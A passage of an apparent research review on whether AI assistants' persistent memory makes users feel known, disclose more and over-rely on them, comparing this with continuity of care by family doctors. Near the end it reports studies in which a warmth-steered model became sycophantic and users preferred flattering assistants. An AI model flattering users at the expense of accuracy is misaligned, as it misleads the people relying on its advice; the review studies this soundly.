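Patients with more continuity were also more likely to keep taking statins after cardiovascular disease. Studies like these treat following the doctor's advice as a success, which is reasonable when the advice is to take a drug that prevents heart attacks. But they don't measure how often patients follow a familiar doctor's bad advice, so they can't show whether continuity also increases over-reliance.

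Ridd, Peters and Salisbury worked on a questionnaire about the patient-doctor relationship because earlier research had mostly counted visits. On this questionnaire, the University of Bristol's *Patient-Doctor Depth of Relationship scale*, patients rate statements such as "This doctor knows me as a person" from 0 to 4. The researchers called a relationship deep only if the patient scored at or very near the maximum. Engström and colleagues cite the best-known result, that patients had an even chance of a deep relationship after eight consultations with the same GP. In the same model, the chance was about 30% after five and nearly 80% after twenty.

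The Norwegians in the study by Sandvik and colleagues saw a GP 2.7 times a year on average, so eight consultations would take them about three years. A keen user can have eight conversations with an assistant in a day. There is no reason to expect the figure of eight to apply to assistants. Even for doctors, it doesn't mean that the eighth visit creates the bond. Patients who dislike a GP tend to leave before then, so those who reach eight visits are partly a selected group.

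Seeing the same doctor repeatedly doesn't seem to be enough to make patients trust that doctor or feel better able to cope with their health. *Personal continuity and the quality of GP consultations* (2002) found that patients at practices that encouraged or required them to stay with one doctor were no more "enabled", meaning able to understand and cope with their health by their own account, than patients at other practices of similar size. *Relational continuity with primary and secondary care doctors*, which reports interviews with patients in Catalonia, suggests that frequent visits to the same doctor don't produce trust by themselves. If the same is true of AI assistants, repeated use alone won't make people trust one as they would a family doctor.

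### When familiarity does harm

A doctor who knows a patient well may also miss things. Engström and colleagues warn that a GP who feels more empathy for a patient may be more reluctant to raise difficult topics, which can delay a diagnosis. *Revisiting the four core functions (4Cs) of primary care* (Jimenez, Matchar and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work suggesting that enforced continuity can also delay diagnosis, as well as limit patients' choice.

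Patients can contribute to the problem by not seeking a second opinion. A patient with a perfect continuity score has, by definition, seen no other GP during the period the score covers. If her doctor decided early on that her headaches came from stress, no other GP has had a chance to disagree.

Stored notes could have a similar effect. If an assistant has saved "headaches caused by stress", it may start from that explanation whenever the user mentions headaches. With memory off, it would consider them without that note, although the same model might well make the same mistake.

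### Does it matter who holds the information?

Doctors who share records offer a rough test of what information can do without a close relationship. About 95% of Norwegian GPs work in group practices, where colleagues can open a patient's notes, but doctors at out-of-hours services can't. Hetlevik and colleagues found that emergency admissions were only 0.6% higher where patients' use of other daytime GPs was one standard deviation higher, but 5.3% higher where their use of out-of-hours services was one standard deviation higher. Neither was clearly linked to deaths.

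The study doesn't establish that a good record can replace the usual GP. Patients may know the other doctors in the practice too, and people who can't get a daytime appointment may use out-of-hours care more. The study also compares doctors with other doctors, all of whom can examine a patient and are responsible for what they decide.

In *The Effects of Information Continuity and Interpersonal Continuity on Physician Services Online*, Xuan, Guo and Lu (2022) separated the effects of information from those of the relationship more directly. They collected data on 7,200 patients who had written to 360 doctors about diabetes on Haodf.com, a large Chinese health platform. They measured informational continuity by whether a patient mentioned earlier hospital treatment, how many test results or other records she supplied, and how many words she wrote about the treatment. Interpersonal continuity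 meant that the online doctor had already treated her in person.

Patients who wrote more about their earlier treatment waited longer for replies, but they got longer replies and had more exchanges with the doctor. Those who supplied more records got shorter and quicker replies, possibly because the doctor had less to ask. Both groups were more likely to buy another consultation from the same doctor. This link was about a quarter stronger for written accounts if the doctor had also treated the patient in person, but in-person treatment made no detectable difference to the link for records.

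Patients came back more often when they had supplied more information, and a prior relationship added fairly little. The study can't show that the information brought them back, since people with more complicated diabetes probably write more and need more consultations. Its measures are also crude, because a long reply isn't necessarily a good one and nobody measured the patients' health. The text also describes one effect as positive although its coefficient is negative.

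### Which parts could stored text supply?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how continuity might work, and the one that best fits an assistant's stored text is the doctor's accumulated knowledge of the patient. In studies reviewed by Kartikapallil and colleagues, patients with several illnesses described how tiring it was to "re-educate and re-inform" a new doctor at each appointment. An assistant's memory can spare people that repetition, which is the benefit OpenAI first advertised.

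Much of what a doctor knows about a patient never reaches the notes. Sandvik and colleagues cite Hjortdahl's survey of 133 Norwegian GPs, in which it took at least a year, and often five, to build up extensive knowledge of a patient. Locums, who stand in for absent GPs, may have a patient's notes without having known her. In research cited by Kartikapallil and colleagues, locums were very aware of having less information than the regular doctor. An assistant with memory is more like a well-briefed locum than a family doctor, though unlike the locum it is not a qualified doctor.

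An assistant has one advantage over both, because a typed conversation is already a complete record of what the user told it. The system loses details only when it picks out notes or writes a summary. Hospitals have a similar problem with the summaries they send to GPs when patients go home. In Britain, newly qualified doctors write more than 90% of these summaries, according to research quoted by Kartikapallil and colleagues, and struggle to decide what to include.

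Doctors who see a patient repeatedly can also compare how she looks and behaves with how she normally does. GPs in the British studies described tracking patients' movement, speech and mental sharpness this way. An assistant with dated notes could make part of this comparison, for example by pointing out that a user has mentioned headaches in four of the past six months. One connected to a fitness tracker could pick up a fall in her daily steps. But it would miss a new limp or slightly slurred speech unless she mentioned it or the system had another way to detect it. The doctor's observation is often valuable because the patient hasn't noticed the change herself.

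Written notes can probably help people feel known, too. In *Barriers to Early Presentation amongst Rural Residents Experiencing Symptoms of Colorectal Cancer*, people who felt that their GP knew them were happy to see him about symptoms. One of them assumed that some of the GP's knowledge came from a computer, saying "he's probably read up before you walk into the surgery". Some of the patients Goff and colleagues interviewed were content to see any GP, because they trusted GPs' expertise and knew that any of them could open the record. An AI assistant has the notes but doesn't belong to a trusted profession.

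Hjortdahl found that GPs' sense of responsibility for a patient rose about fivefold within a year of getting to know her, and sixteenfold over five years. This could explain why a GP chases a late test result or rings a patient who has missed an appointment. Developers can program an assistant to send reminders, which might achieve some of the same results, but storing more notes about a user doesn't make anyone accountable for her care.

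Patients can also feel accountable to a doctor they know. In interviews cited by Kartikapallil and colleagues, patients suggested that this was partly why they followed treatment more closely. A patient who has stopped taking her statins, for example, knows she will have to tell her GP at her next appointment. An assistant that remembers the prescription can ask her about it too, but research on doctors can't show whether people feel they owe software an honest answer.

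## Does being remembered make people feel closer to an assistant and tell it more?

People usually find an assistant warmer or more attentive when it brings up something they told it earlier. Whether they also feel closer to it or tell it more is less clear. In a South Korean welfare programme, people living alone gave roughly twice as many details about their health problems to a chatbot with memory as others gave to an earlier version without memory. But in an online experiment, people felt more comfortable talking about loneliness to a chatbot that promised to forget them.

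These studies measure how close people feel to an assistant and how much they tell it. These are the studies' nearest measures of whether people feel known, which is the first step from memory to over-reliance. Most of the studies are small or short, and several changed other things along with memory.

### Three theories and their predictions

In 1956, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the word "parasocial" for the bond audiences form with television and radio performers. A viewer who watches the same host every evening comes to feel that she knows him. Since he never learns anything about her, the bond must come from her seeing him again and again. Applied to assistants, the theory predicts that repeated exposure will make people feel closer to an assistant whether or not it remembers anything.

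Unlike Horton and Wohl's performer, who controlled the conversation, a chatbot replies and lets the user steer. With persistent memory, it also stores facts about the user, which almost reverses the original situation. The viewer knows the host's jokes and family stories, but the host knows none of hers. A chatbot's notes may cover the user's job, headaches and children's names, while the user has learned very little about the chatbot. The relationship is still one-sided in that only the user has confided anything.

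Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes how two people get to know each other. As Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel explain in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), people weigh the likely rewards of disclosing something against the risks, and they generally move from superficial to intimate subjects as trust grows. An assistant's memory should help this process, because each conversation can start where the last one stopped. But it also makes disclosure riskier, since what a person says can come up again later. People sometimes tell a stranger on a train things they wouldn't tell a friend, because they don't expect to meet the stranger again.

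The third theory, computers as social actors, comes from experiments that Clifford Nass and colleagues began publishing in the 1990s. They found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know computers aren't people. In one experiment, people rated a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. A later study by Ho and colleagues is consistent with this. According to *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), talking about feelings had similar effects whether participants believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Trained people wrote the replies in both cases. If people treat memory like this too, an assistant that asks how a daughter's exam went should please them much as a colleague would, and one that forgets should hurt them.

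The theories differ most in their predictions about an assistant without memory. In the parasocial account, it can still become a familiar presence, like the television host. Social penetration theory suggests that people will not grow much closer to it, because every conversation goes back to small talk. If Nass and colleagues are right, people may take its forgetting as rudeness.

Researchers were building software for long relationships well before language models. Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard defined relational agents as software meant to form a lasting social and emotional bond with its user, as Rahman, Nasri and colleagues recount in *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026). In 2005 Bickmore and Picard reported an experiment in which 101 people used an exercise programme daily for a month. Those whose animated adviser had relationship-building skills liked, respected and trusted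 it more than those with a purely task-oriented adviser. The skills included small talk, empathy and talk about earlier sessions, so the result doesn't show how much memory contributed.

### Memory makes software seem warmer or more attentive

Studies can isolate perceived memory by storing the same information about everyone and varying how much of it the software shows. Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023) did roughly this in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, with 169 people recruited through university noticeboards. Participants talked to a chatbot about flossing once a week for three weeks. The chatbot quoted what one group had written the week before, paraphrased what another had written, and mentioned the earlier conversation to the third only in general terms.

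Participants found the chatbot more intelligent and more engaged when it quoted or paraphrased them, but they weren't more eager to keep using it and didn't write longer answers.

Quoting people also made them more likely to agree that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information. This was the only one of six privacy statements to show a statistically significant difference. If memory had no effect on privacy concerns, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence. Average agreement was also below the midpoint of the scale on all six statements. But flossing is a mild subject, and people might well react differently to an assistant that quoted their words about depression.

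The researchers then interviewed 15 of the participants and showed them all three versions. Every interviewee ranked the general references last. Ten preferred paraphrases, which some compared to a friend recalling an earlier chat, and five preferred exact quotations. Some interviewees called the quotations "creepy", while others valued them because they didn't trust a chatbot to reword what they had said. One was alarmed at first to find that the chatbot recorded everything, but then decided it didn't matter much for a topic like dental hygiene.

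More recently, *Not Forgotten* (Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues, 2026) studied a humanoid robot head called Kim. People filled in a questionnaire about their name, comfort food, hobby and a few other preferences, and the researchers entered the answers into Kim's memory. A week later, 43 of these people, mostly students, each watched two videos of Kim responding to the same six prompts. In one video, Kim gave generic responses, such as suggesting pizza. In the other, it used the participant's questionnaire answers, for example suggesting ramen because that was their favourite comfort food.

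Participants rated the robot that used their answers as more trustworthy (d = 0.62) and warmer (d = 0.56), both medium effects. Unlike participants in the flossing study, they didn't find it more intelligent or rational overall. The average trustworthiness rating rose from 3.21 to 4.09 on a 1-to-7 scale, so even with memory, the average participant was roughly neutral about trusting Kim.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues also found no change in how disturbing the robot seemed (d = 0.00), and concluded that recall hadn't caused discomfort. But average disturbance was about 4.2 out of 7 in both videos, so participants found Kim slightly unsettling with or without memory. A reminder of a favourite soup was also unlikely to frighten anyone. Twenty-seven people preferred the robot with memory and 16 preferred the other, but that split could easily have arisen by chance.

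The experiment tested personalisation more than memory in the everyday sense, because participants had never talked to Kim. The personalised answers were also better. Someone who loves ramen has a reason to prefer a robot that suggests it, whether the robot learned of this preference from a conversation or a form, or just guessed.

### Do people tell an assistant more if it remembers?

CareCall is a voice chatbot that makes weekly calls of two or three minutes to people in South Korea who live alone. Local governments use it to find people at risk of dying alone, and in most areas officials monitor the recordings and get in touch if someone reports a problem such as skipping meals. CareCall had no memory until September 2022, when a language model began summarising what people said about their health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they visited, so that CareCall could use the summary in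 later calls.

*Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,252 calls from people's first ten weeks with CareCall. Sixty-six people had the version with memory and 81 had the one without. The researchers counted how often people gave details on various subjects, beyond simple answers such as "I'm not feeling well".

| Details about | Per 100 calls with memory | Per 100 calls without memory |
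|---|---|---|
| Health problems | 59 | 27 |
| Medical treatment | 32 | 13 |
| Meals | 18 | 4 |
| Sleep | 11 | 8 |
| Physical activity | 12 | 22 |

All of these differences except the one for sleep were statistically significant. CareCall limited each call to 15 exchanges, so talking more about health left less room for other subjects, which may be why people said less about physical activity. They still shared more details overall, about 1.5 per call with memory compared with 0.9 without it.

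However, the study did not assign people to the two groups at random. The groups lived in different municipalities and used CareCall in different months, and ChatGPT came out while the memory group was still taking calls. The researchers also excluded 27 of the 93 people otherwise eligible for the memory group because CareCall had never referred to an earlier call with them, a test they couldn't apply to the other group. CareCall can only refer back to something a person has mentioned, so the exclusion probably removed some of the people who said least, which alone would make the memory group look more forthcoming.

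Because of how the researchers counted details, people could also score higher without becoming any more willing to confide. One of their examples of a health detail is a person saying that their legs still hurt. That is the obvious answer to "How is your leg feeling?", a question that CareCall was much more likely to ask if it had memory. The researchers also counted repeated information, which is sensible for a welfare check because officials want to know whether someone is still in pain.

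*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers replayed an assistant's responses and sampled a new user turn each time, which is possible only with simulated users. Most of the extra disclosures with memory were confirmations of details the assistant had carried over from an earlier session. Removing only the mentions of those details from a response eliminated most of its effect on the next user turn. Simulated users can't show how people feel, but these results show that memory can raise a count of disclosures simply by giving users something to confirm.

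Some CareCall users did more than confirm the information it already had. In his fourth call, one man angrily asked it whether it was an answering machine. In the sixth, it asked about his back pain. In the ninth, when it asked only whether he had slept well, he mentioned that he was taking psychiatric medication. Jo and colleagues also interviewed nine users of the memory version. One said he had mostly answered yes or no until CareCall began asking about his pills and his doctor. Another found it too personal when CareCall asked what kind of medication he took, and usually avoided such questions by saying he was doing all right.

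RECALLbot, a chatbot that Jiang, Zheng and colleagues presented in 2026, increased disclosure and trust in a sample from the general population, according to Rahman and colleagues. But RECALLbot combined memory with user controls and disclosures about itself, so memory may have caused only part of the effect. An earlier three-week study, which *Before Bringing It Up* cites, found that a chatbot's own disclosures encouraged people to disclose more deeply.

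### When people prefer to be forgotten

In a 2025 experiment, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel tested the stranger-on-a-train idea directly. They recruited 127 Americans online to have two short conversations with a chatbot, about a day apart. For half of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared, and it displayed the first conversation above the second. For the other half, it introduced itself as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember anything. In fact, the software logged both groups' messages. In one conversation, the chatbot asked about loneliness and lost relationships, and in the other it asked about things like books, music and cooking, in random order.

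When the first conversation was about loneliness, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (about 5.9 against 5.2 out of 7). When they had talked about books and music the day before, this difference disappeared, and they enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion (5.7 against 4.8). This is close to what social penetration theory predicts. A companion that asks about painful losses at the first meeting is asking too soon, whereas people tolerate such questions from a stranger.

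Participants' comments support this reading. One wrote that since the chatbot wouldn't remember anything, "I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another, who had the companion, suspected it was being friendly in order to harvest information. The quantitative results are less clear, because only about 30 people were in each combination of chatbot and order, and the researchers compared many outcomes. They didn't find that either group wrote significantly more or considered themselves more honest. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the stranger may have put people at ease, the companion may have put them off, or both.

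Participants felt closer to the chatbot after the second conversation than after the first, whether it acted as a companion or as a stranger that claimed to have forgotten them. This fits Horton and Wohl's account better than the others, because even the stranger had become more familiar to participants. The increase was small, though, from 2.60 to 2.89 on a seven-point scale.

A promise to forget may help people raise something difficult for the first time, while memory helps them elaborate on things they have already mentioned. This would explain both the CareCall results and this experiment, but no study here tested both effects.

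This would also differ from how people treat doctors, since patients tend to save sensitive matters for a GP they know. A GP they have never met still keeps a record and may see them again, so they gain few of the advantages of talking to a stranger on a train. When their own GP remembers what they said, professional duties of confidentiality limit what happens to it. Several people in the companion group worried about what would happen to what they had shared.

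### Feeling remembered also depends on the relationship

Researchers can better see how a relationship develops over repeated conversations. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 university students talk to InteLLA, a voice agent with memory, for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. InteLLA opened each later session by bringing up something from the previous one. After each session, the students rated how familiar InteLLA felt, how comfortable they were discussing personal matters, how well it remembered and understood them, and how good and enjoyable the conversation was.

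InteLLA's stored information about each student grew every day, but the students' ratings of its memory didn't rise. The average change was 0.001 points per session on a seven-point scale. Only comfort with disclosure increased reliably, by about 0.08 points per session.

To find out what came first, the researchers tested whether the rating of one thing after a session predicted the rating of another after the next session. For memory and disclosure, their model was

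D(i, t+1) = α(i) + β·M(i, t) + ρ·D(i, t) + γ·s(t) + error.

Here D(i, t) is student i's comfort with disclosure after session t, and M(i, t) is how well the student felt remembered. The term α(i) accounts for lasting differences between students, so a naturally talkative student doesn't distort the result. The ρ term accounts for how comfortable the student already was, and γ for any steady trend over the sessions. The estimate of β was 0.165, which means that if a student rated InteLLA's memory one point higher after Tuesday's session, the model would predict their comfort with disclosure to be about 0.17 points higher after Wednesday's.

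Perceived memory was also higher when the previous session had been more enjoyable (0.34 points for each extra point of enjoyment), and it rose with earlier familiarity (0.29) and earlier disclosure (0.27). Students who were getting on well with InteLLA seem to have noticed its memory more, or given it more credit. The link with disclosure could also arise simply because students who told InteLLA more gave it more to remember.

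Feeling remembered may make people feel closer to an assistant, but feeling close may well also make them feel remembered, which makes surveys of users hard to interpret. The study by Sumida and colleagues can't show how large each effect is, because every student had the same memory system and there was no comparison group without one. Their questionnaire also combined "remembers past conversations" with "understands me" in a single score, which measures more than memory because people can feel understood by someone they have just met. The study measured disclosure by how comfortable students said they were with it, which may differ from what they actually told InteLLA.

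### When memory fails or disappears

People can get annoyed when an assistant forgets what they told it, even if nobody promised that it would remember. In the recordings of CareCall without memory, one man had already said he was in hospital for diabetes. When he mentioned seeing a doctor, CareCall asked if everything was all right, and he paused before explaining that he needed insulin. A woman whose leg pain kept her at home sighed when it asked whether she exercised. When it asked in a later call whether she had any pain, she told it to stop, because she was always in pain.

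Memory could also lead to tactless questions and remarks. CareCall repeatedly asked an 86-year-old woman about her back and told her she would soon feel better, and she replied that she was too old for that. It asked another woman, who had lost some of her teeth, how her teeth were. One interviewee objected to the memory feature altogether because he didn't want to be reminded that he had been ill.

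One student told Sumida and colleagues in an interview that after InteLLA forgot the name of the student's cat and repeated its questions, the student stopped trying to build a relationship with it and began treating the sessions as "speaking practice". Sumida and colleagues suggest that the student might have forgiven a person for the same lapse. If so, the idea that people treat computers as social actors has a limit. People may welcome being remembered by software much as they would by a friend, but when it forgets, they can decide that it was only ever a tool.

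It is unclear how long such disappointments usually last. Perceived memory dropped sharply in 24 of the 202 transitions between consecutive InteLLA sessions, and returned to its earlier level after 16 of those drops. Some recovery would happen even without any repair, because unusually low ratings tend to be followed by more typical ones. The researchers also didn't establish how many of the drops followed an actual memory failure.

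People who use chatbots as companions can react much more strongly. In interviews, some have described grief when a companion lost its memory of them or changed. Others keep their own documents of shared history and important facts and give them to the chatbot at the start of each new conversation, a manual version of what Google's import tool now does between assistants. Jo and colleagues also cite research finding that Replika, a companion app that advertises a "memory bank", often failed to recall important things, which got in the way of users' attempts to bond with it.

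These interviews show that some people care a great deal about being remembered, but not how common this is. People who are grieving for a chatbot are much more likely to volunteer for a study about it than people who didn't mind the loss. The grief may also be about more than memory, since an update that erases a companion's memory can change its personality too.

### Why effects may shrink over weeks of use

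The largest trials so far, including one by Google DeepMind, have found small effects of memory on how close people feel to an assistant, or none. These results conflict less than they seem to with those from short studies and videos, which have several features that could make memory's effect look larger than it is in daily life.

Everyone in Kim's study saw the robot with and without memory in one sitting, so the difference was easy to notice. Someone who has used one assistant for a month has no such comparison. Memory is also more surprising at first. One CareCall user laughed and asked how it could remember her physiotherapy, but another, who had been getting calls for four months, said the same weekly question about his leg sometimes bored him.

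The videos also had a much higher concentration of remembered facts than normal conversation. Kim had six prompts to answer and six facts to use. In CareCall's memory group, 27 of the 93 eligible people went ten weeks without a single reference to an earlier call. If memory had raised closeness by 0.6 standard deviations among the other 66 and had no effect on these 27, the average effect across the group would have been 0.6 × 66/93, or about 0.43. It would be smaller still if people needed regular reminders to keep feeling remembered.

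Over several weeks, an assistant's memory can develop errors, whereas the facts in Kim's study came straight from a recent questionnaire. If repeated exposure makes any chatbot more familiar, as it did with the one that introduced itself as a stranger, the difference that memory makes in the first conversation could also shrink by the tenth.

Small studies also tend to exaggerate effects for a statistical reason. With 43 participants and the strict threshold that Aschenbrenner and colleagues used, the observed effect on sociability had to reach a d of roughly 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2, the result would be significant only when chance had about doubled the estimate. Significant results get more attention from journals and readers, so the effects that become well known are often inflated.

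A short study can also miss effects that build slowly. The InteLLA students' comfort with disclosure rose by about 0.7 points over ten sessions, which a one-day experiment would not have detected. But there was no comparison group using InteLLA without memory of earlier sessions, so either the system's memory or the students' growing familiarity with it could explain the rise.

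## Does memory change what people take an assistant to be: a tool, a friend or a clinician?

In the largest trial to measure how memory affects people's view of an assistant, memory made it seem slightly more like a friend and slightly less like a tool. The trial didn't measure whether people saw it as a doctor or therapist, and no known study has compared this with memory on and off. Whether memory changes how much people see an assistant as a clinician is therefore still a guess.

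### A month of conversations with and without memory

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, enrolled 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Participants talked to an AI assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Of those enrolled, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial.

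The researchers randomly assigned three things, including the topic. Half the participants picked subjects from their own lives, such as health, careers and relationships, and the other half debated UK policy with an assistant that argued for each proposal.

The experiment also varied memory. For half the participants, a second language model, GPT-4o, summarised each conversation, and from the second day the assistant's prompt contained these summaries and an instruction to use them. For everyone else, the assistant had no record of earlier conversations. The summaries covered the user's facts, preferences and feelings, the advice the assistant had given, and anything it had claimed about itself. Memory therefore also kept the assistant's character consistent, which might make it seem more like a friend even if it knew nothing about the user.

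The last was manner, which the researchers controlled from inside the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. From thousands of paired replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and one avoiding it, the researchers derived another list of numbers, a steering vector v. They then added a multiple of it to the activations h at one of the model's layers:

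h′ = h + λv.

Each participant used the assistant at one of five settings of λ between −1 and 1 for the whole month. At λ = 1 the assistant was warm and personal, with jokes, simulated emotions and claims of personal experience. At 0 the model behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Users can't easily undo the setting by asking the assistant to talk like a close friend, which is an advantage over written instructions.

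Every Friday, participants completed the phrase "I view this AI assistant" on a slider from 0 ("More like a tool") to 100 ("More like a friend"). The table gives the average effects on this and other 100-point scales. The figures for manner compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Rating | Warm rather than cold manner | Personal rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
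|---|---|---|---|
| Friend rather than tool | +14.48 | +5.72 | +2.98 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 | +5.42 | +4.53 |
| Likeable | +7.40 | +2.08 | no clear effect |
| Engaging | +5.44 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Helpful | no clear effect | −4.34 | no clear effect |

The 95% confidence interval for memory's effect on the friend rating runs from 0.47 to 5.50 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate, but it is small even at the upper end. The average participant still considered the assistant more of a tool than a friend. Prior use made a larger difference, as people who had used AI heavily before the trial rated the assistant 7.4 points closer to a friend than those who had rarely or never used it.

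The ratings also stayed stable over the month. People seem to have formed a view of the assistant within a week and kept it. If memory worked like a patient and a GP getting to know each other, we would expect the gap between the groups to have widened as the summaries accumulated.

Memory also had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some markers of relational health but mostly had null effects. The assistant's warm manner had more effect, raising participants' sense that the assistant understood them by 10.34 points and their reliance on it by 2.71, though it did not make the assistant seem any more helpful. The researchers measured reliance by asking whether participants had acted on the assistant's advice or used its information that week, and whether they wished they could consult it between sessions.

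These averages may hide a larger effect of memory on some conversations. Recalling someone's headaches may affect how she sees an assistant more than recalling her opinion of a tax, but the researchers' main statistical model has no term for the combination of memory and topic. If memory had no effect on people debating policy, its effect on people discussing their own lives would have to be about 6 points to produce the overall average of 2.98, since the two topic groups were almost equal in size. An effect of that size would be worth knowing about, but it would still be less than half the effect of manner.

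The model is also much weaker than current assistants, and a month of summaries contains much less information than several years of chats and connected medical data. Memory could matter more now, or it could matter less if people have come to expect it.

### Warmth can pass for memory

Participants noticed the memory, so a failure to notice it can't explain its small effect. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose assistant had memory averaged 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose assistant didn't.

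That score of 33 is odd, because those participants' assistants remembered nothing. The assistants' manner explains part of it. Among participants whose assistants had no memory, the relationship-seeking versions scored 13.2 points higher on this question than the others. A warm assistant shows interest in the user, and people may take that interest as a sign that it knows them. A remark such as "I know how much your work means to you" sounds as if it draws on last week's conversation, even if the user first mentioned her work two minutes ago.

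In surveys of ordinary users, an assistant's warmth could explain both why people feel remembered by it and why they call it a friend. If so, someone who switches memory off may still feel known.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion may be why real memory added so little. The figures allow a rough check of the reverse possibility, that a warm manner makes an assistant seem like a friend because it makes it seem to remember. Real memory raised the feeling of being remembered by 50.6 points and the friend rating by 2.98. At that rate, the extra 13.2 points from a warm manner would raise the friend rating by

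13.2 × 2.98 / 50.6 ≈ 0.8 points,

out of the 14.48 that manner produced. The calculation assumes that feeling remembered has the same effect whatever causes it, which may be wrong, but the answer would have to be out by a factor of nine before it explained even half of manner's effect.

The comparison between manner and memory isn't quite fair. Memory was either on or off, whereas the 14.48-point difference for manner is between deliberately warm models and deliberately cold ones, which hardly anyone sells. The two groups were 1.5 units of λ apart on average. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as λ = 0.27. If the friend rating rose in a straight line with λ, going from 0 to 0.27 would add 14.48 × 0.27 / 1.5, or about 2.6 points, which is close to the effect of memory. The true increase is probably larger,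 because the rating peaked at λ = 0.5 and then fell, so it must have risen more steeply before the peak. Still, the realistic choice for a company is between a fairly neutral assistant and a moderately friendly one, and that may matter only a few times as much as memory, or even less.

The same vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied agreement more directly in five experiments with 3,075 people. After three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Offered a choice of styles, most preferred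 the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Feeling understood can evidently come from agreement as well as from an assistant's store of personal facts.

### Friends, therapists and an electric dog

Memory seems to make a much bigger difference in interviews than in the trial. For *Who am I talking to?*, Ergül, Eyrek and Güregen Dereboyu (2025) interviewed 30 ChatGPT users in April 2025. Those who used its memory tended to describe it as a companion. Of this group, 80% had given it a name, and one person said that talking to it was almost like chatting with a close friend. Those who had never used memory saw it more as a search engine, and most thought naming it was unnecessary.

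But these people had chosen for themselves whether to use memory, and 73% of the non-users found the idea of stored conversations disturbing. Someone who regards ChatGPT as a tool has little reason to let it keep a file on her. In that case the perceived role came first and determined the setting. (The paper also attributes quotations to a participant P19 in both groups, aged 28 in one and 21 in the other, so it may be unwise to lean on the details.)

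The therapist role appears more often when researchers ask what people use assistants for. Tseng and Liang (2026), in *Chat, Should I Leave Him?*, collected 90 prompts from 25 people who had sought AI advice about sex, dating and relationships, and interviewed 17 people about how they dealt with its limits. The roles they identified include Interpreter, Therapist and Executive. Going by the names, a user might ask an interpreter what her boyfriend's message meant, ask a therapist why it upset her, and let an executive decide what to do about him. These roles carry different risks. A bad interpretation can mislead her but still leaves the decision to her, while simply accepting a bad decision from the assistant is clearly over-reliance.

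*Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 interactions with AI companions, gathered from Reddit, into ten roles. Friends accounted for 36% and romantic partners for 31%. The other roles included therapist, coach and caretaker, and interactions centred on trust were especially associated with the therapist and caretaker roles. Seeing an assistant as a therapist may make people trust it, but people may equally well call an assistant their therapist because they already trust it with their troubles. People who post about AI companions also aren't typical users.

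Some users assign the role themselves. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which 22 people designed an AI for emotional support. Their designs included a friend, a psychologist, a roommate and an electric dog. When a user tells an assistant to act as a psychologist, the role doesn't depend on memory. Most people probably never go that far. When Skjuve and colleagues looked for people who had customised an AI in a lasting way, they had to turn away 858 of the 1,071 who took the survey. Presumably, nearly all of those 858 pick up an assistant's role from how it behaves.

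These studies show that people use assistants as therapists, but none of them varied the assistant's memory, so they don't show whether people would do this less if the assistant forgot them.

### Does the role change how far people trust it?

An experiment in Shanghai suggests that a perceived role can affect behaviour. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), 132 students played an investment game with a chatbot called Tobi. In each of seven rounds, they used Tobi's analysis to decide how many of 100 virtual coins to invest. Tobi used casual language with 67 students, whom it called "friend", and formal language with the other 65, whom it called "master". Trained staff secretly typed Tobi's messages, and the researchers arranged for the investments to lose money in rounds four and six.

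Students entrusted more coins to the friendly Tobi than to the servant, and their investments stayed steadier after losses. The researchers had expected a friend's failures to hurt trust more, since people might feel let down.

If the same holds for health advice, people might forgive a friendly assistant's mistakes too easily. The game doesn't show that the students were wrong to forgive Tobi, because the researchers had fixed the losses in advance and students had no way of telling good analysis from bad. A servant is also an unusual comparison for a friend, since being called "master" by software might put a student off for reasons that have little to do with trust. A doctor differs from both in having expertise that the patient lacks, but the experiment didn't test the effect of expertise, because Tobi had the same supposed expertise in both roles.

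### Why a tool-to-friend scale can't detect a doctor

The tool-to-friend slider used by Kirk and colleagues doesn't measure professional standing, so two people with opposite views of an assistant's medical authority can give the same answer. Suppose the woman with the headaches has come to think of her assistant as a family doctor. She might place it near the middle, because a doctor is more personal than a tool but isn't a friend, or near the tool end, because she consults it for a purpose. Another user could mark the same point because he thinks of his assistant as a tool with a chatty manner.

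The average also hides how individual users' views changed. A shift of 2.98 points could mean that everyone moved by about three points, or that 6% of people moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. If a few users had begun to see the assistant as a doctor, and they would place a doctor near where they had already placed the assistant on the scale, the average wouldn't reveal the change.

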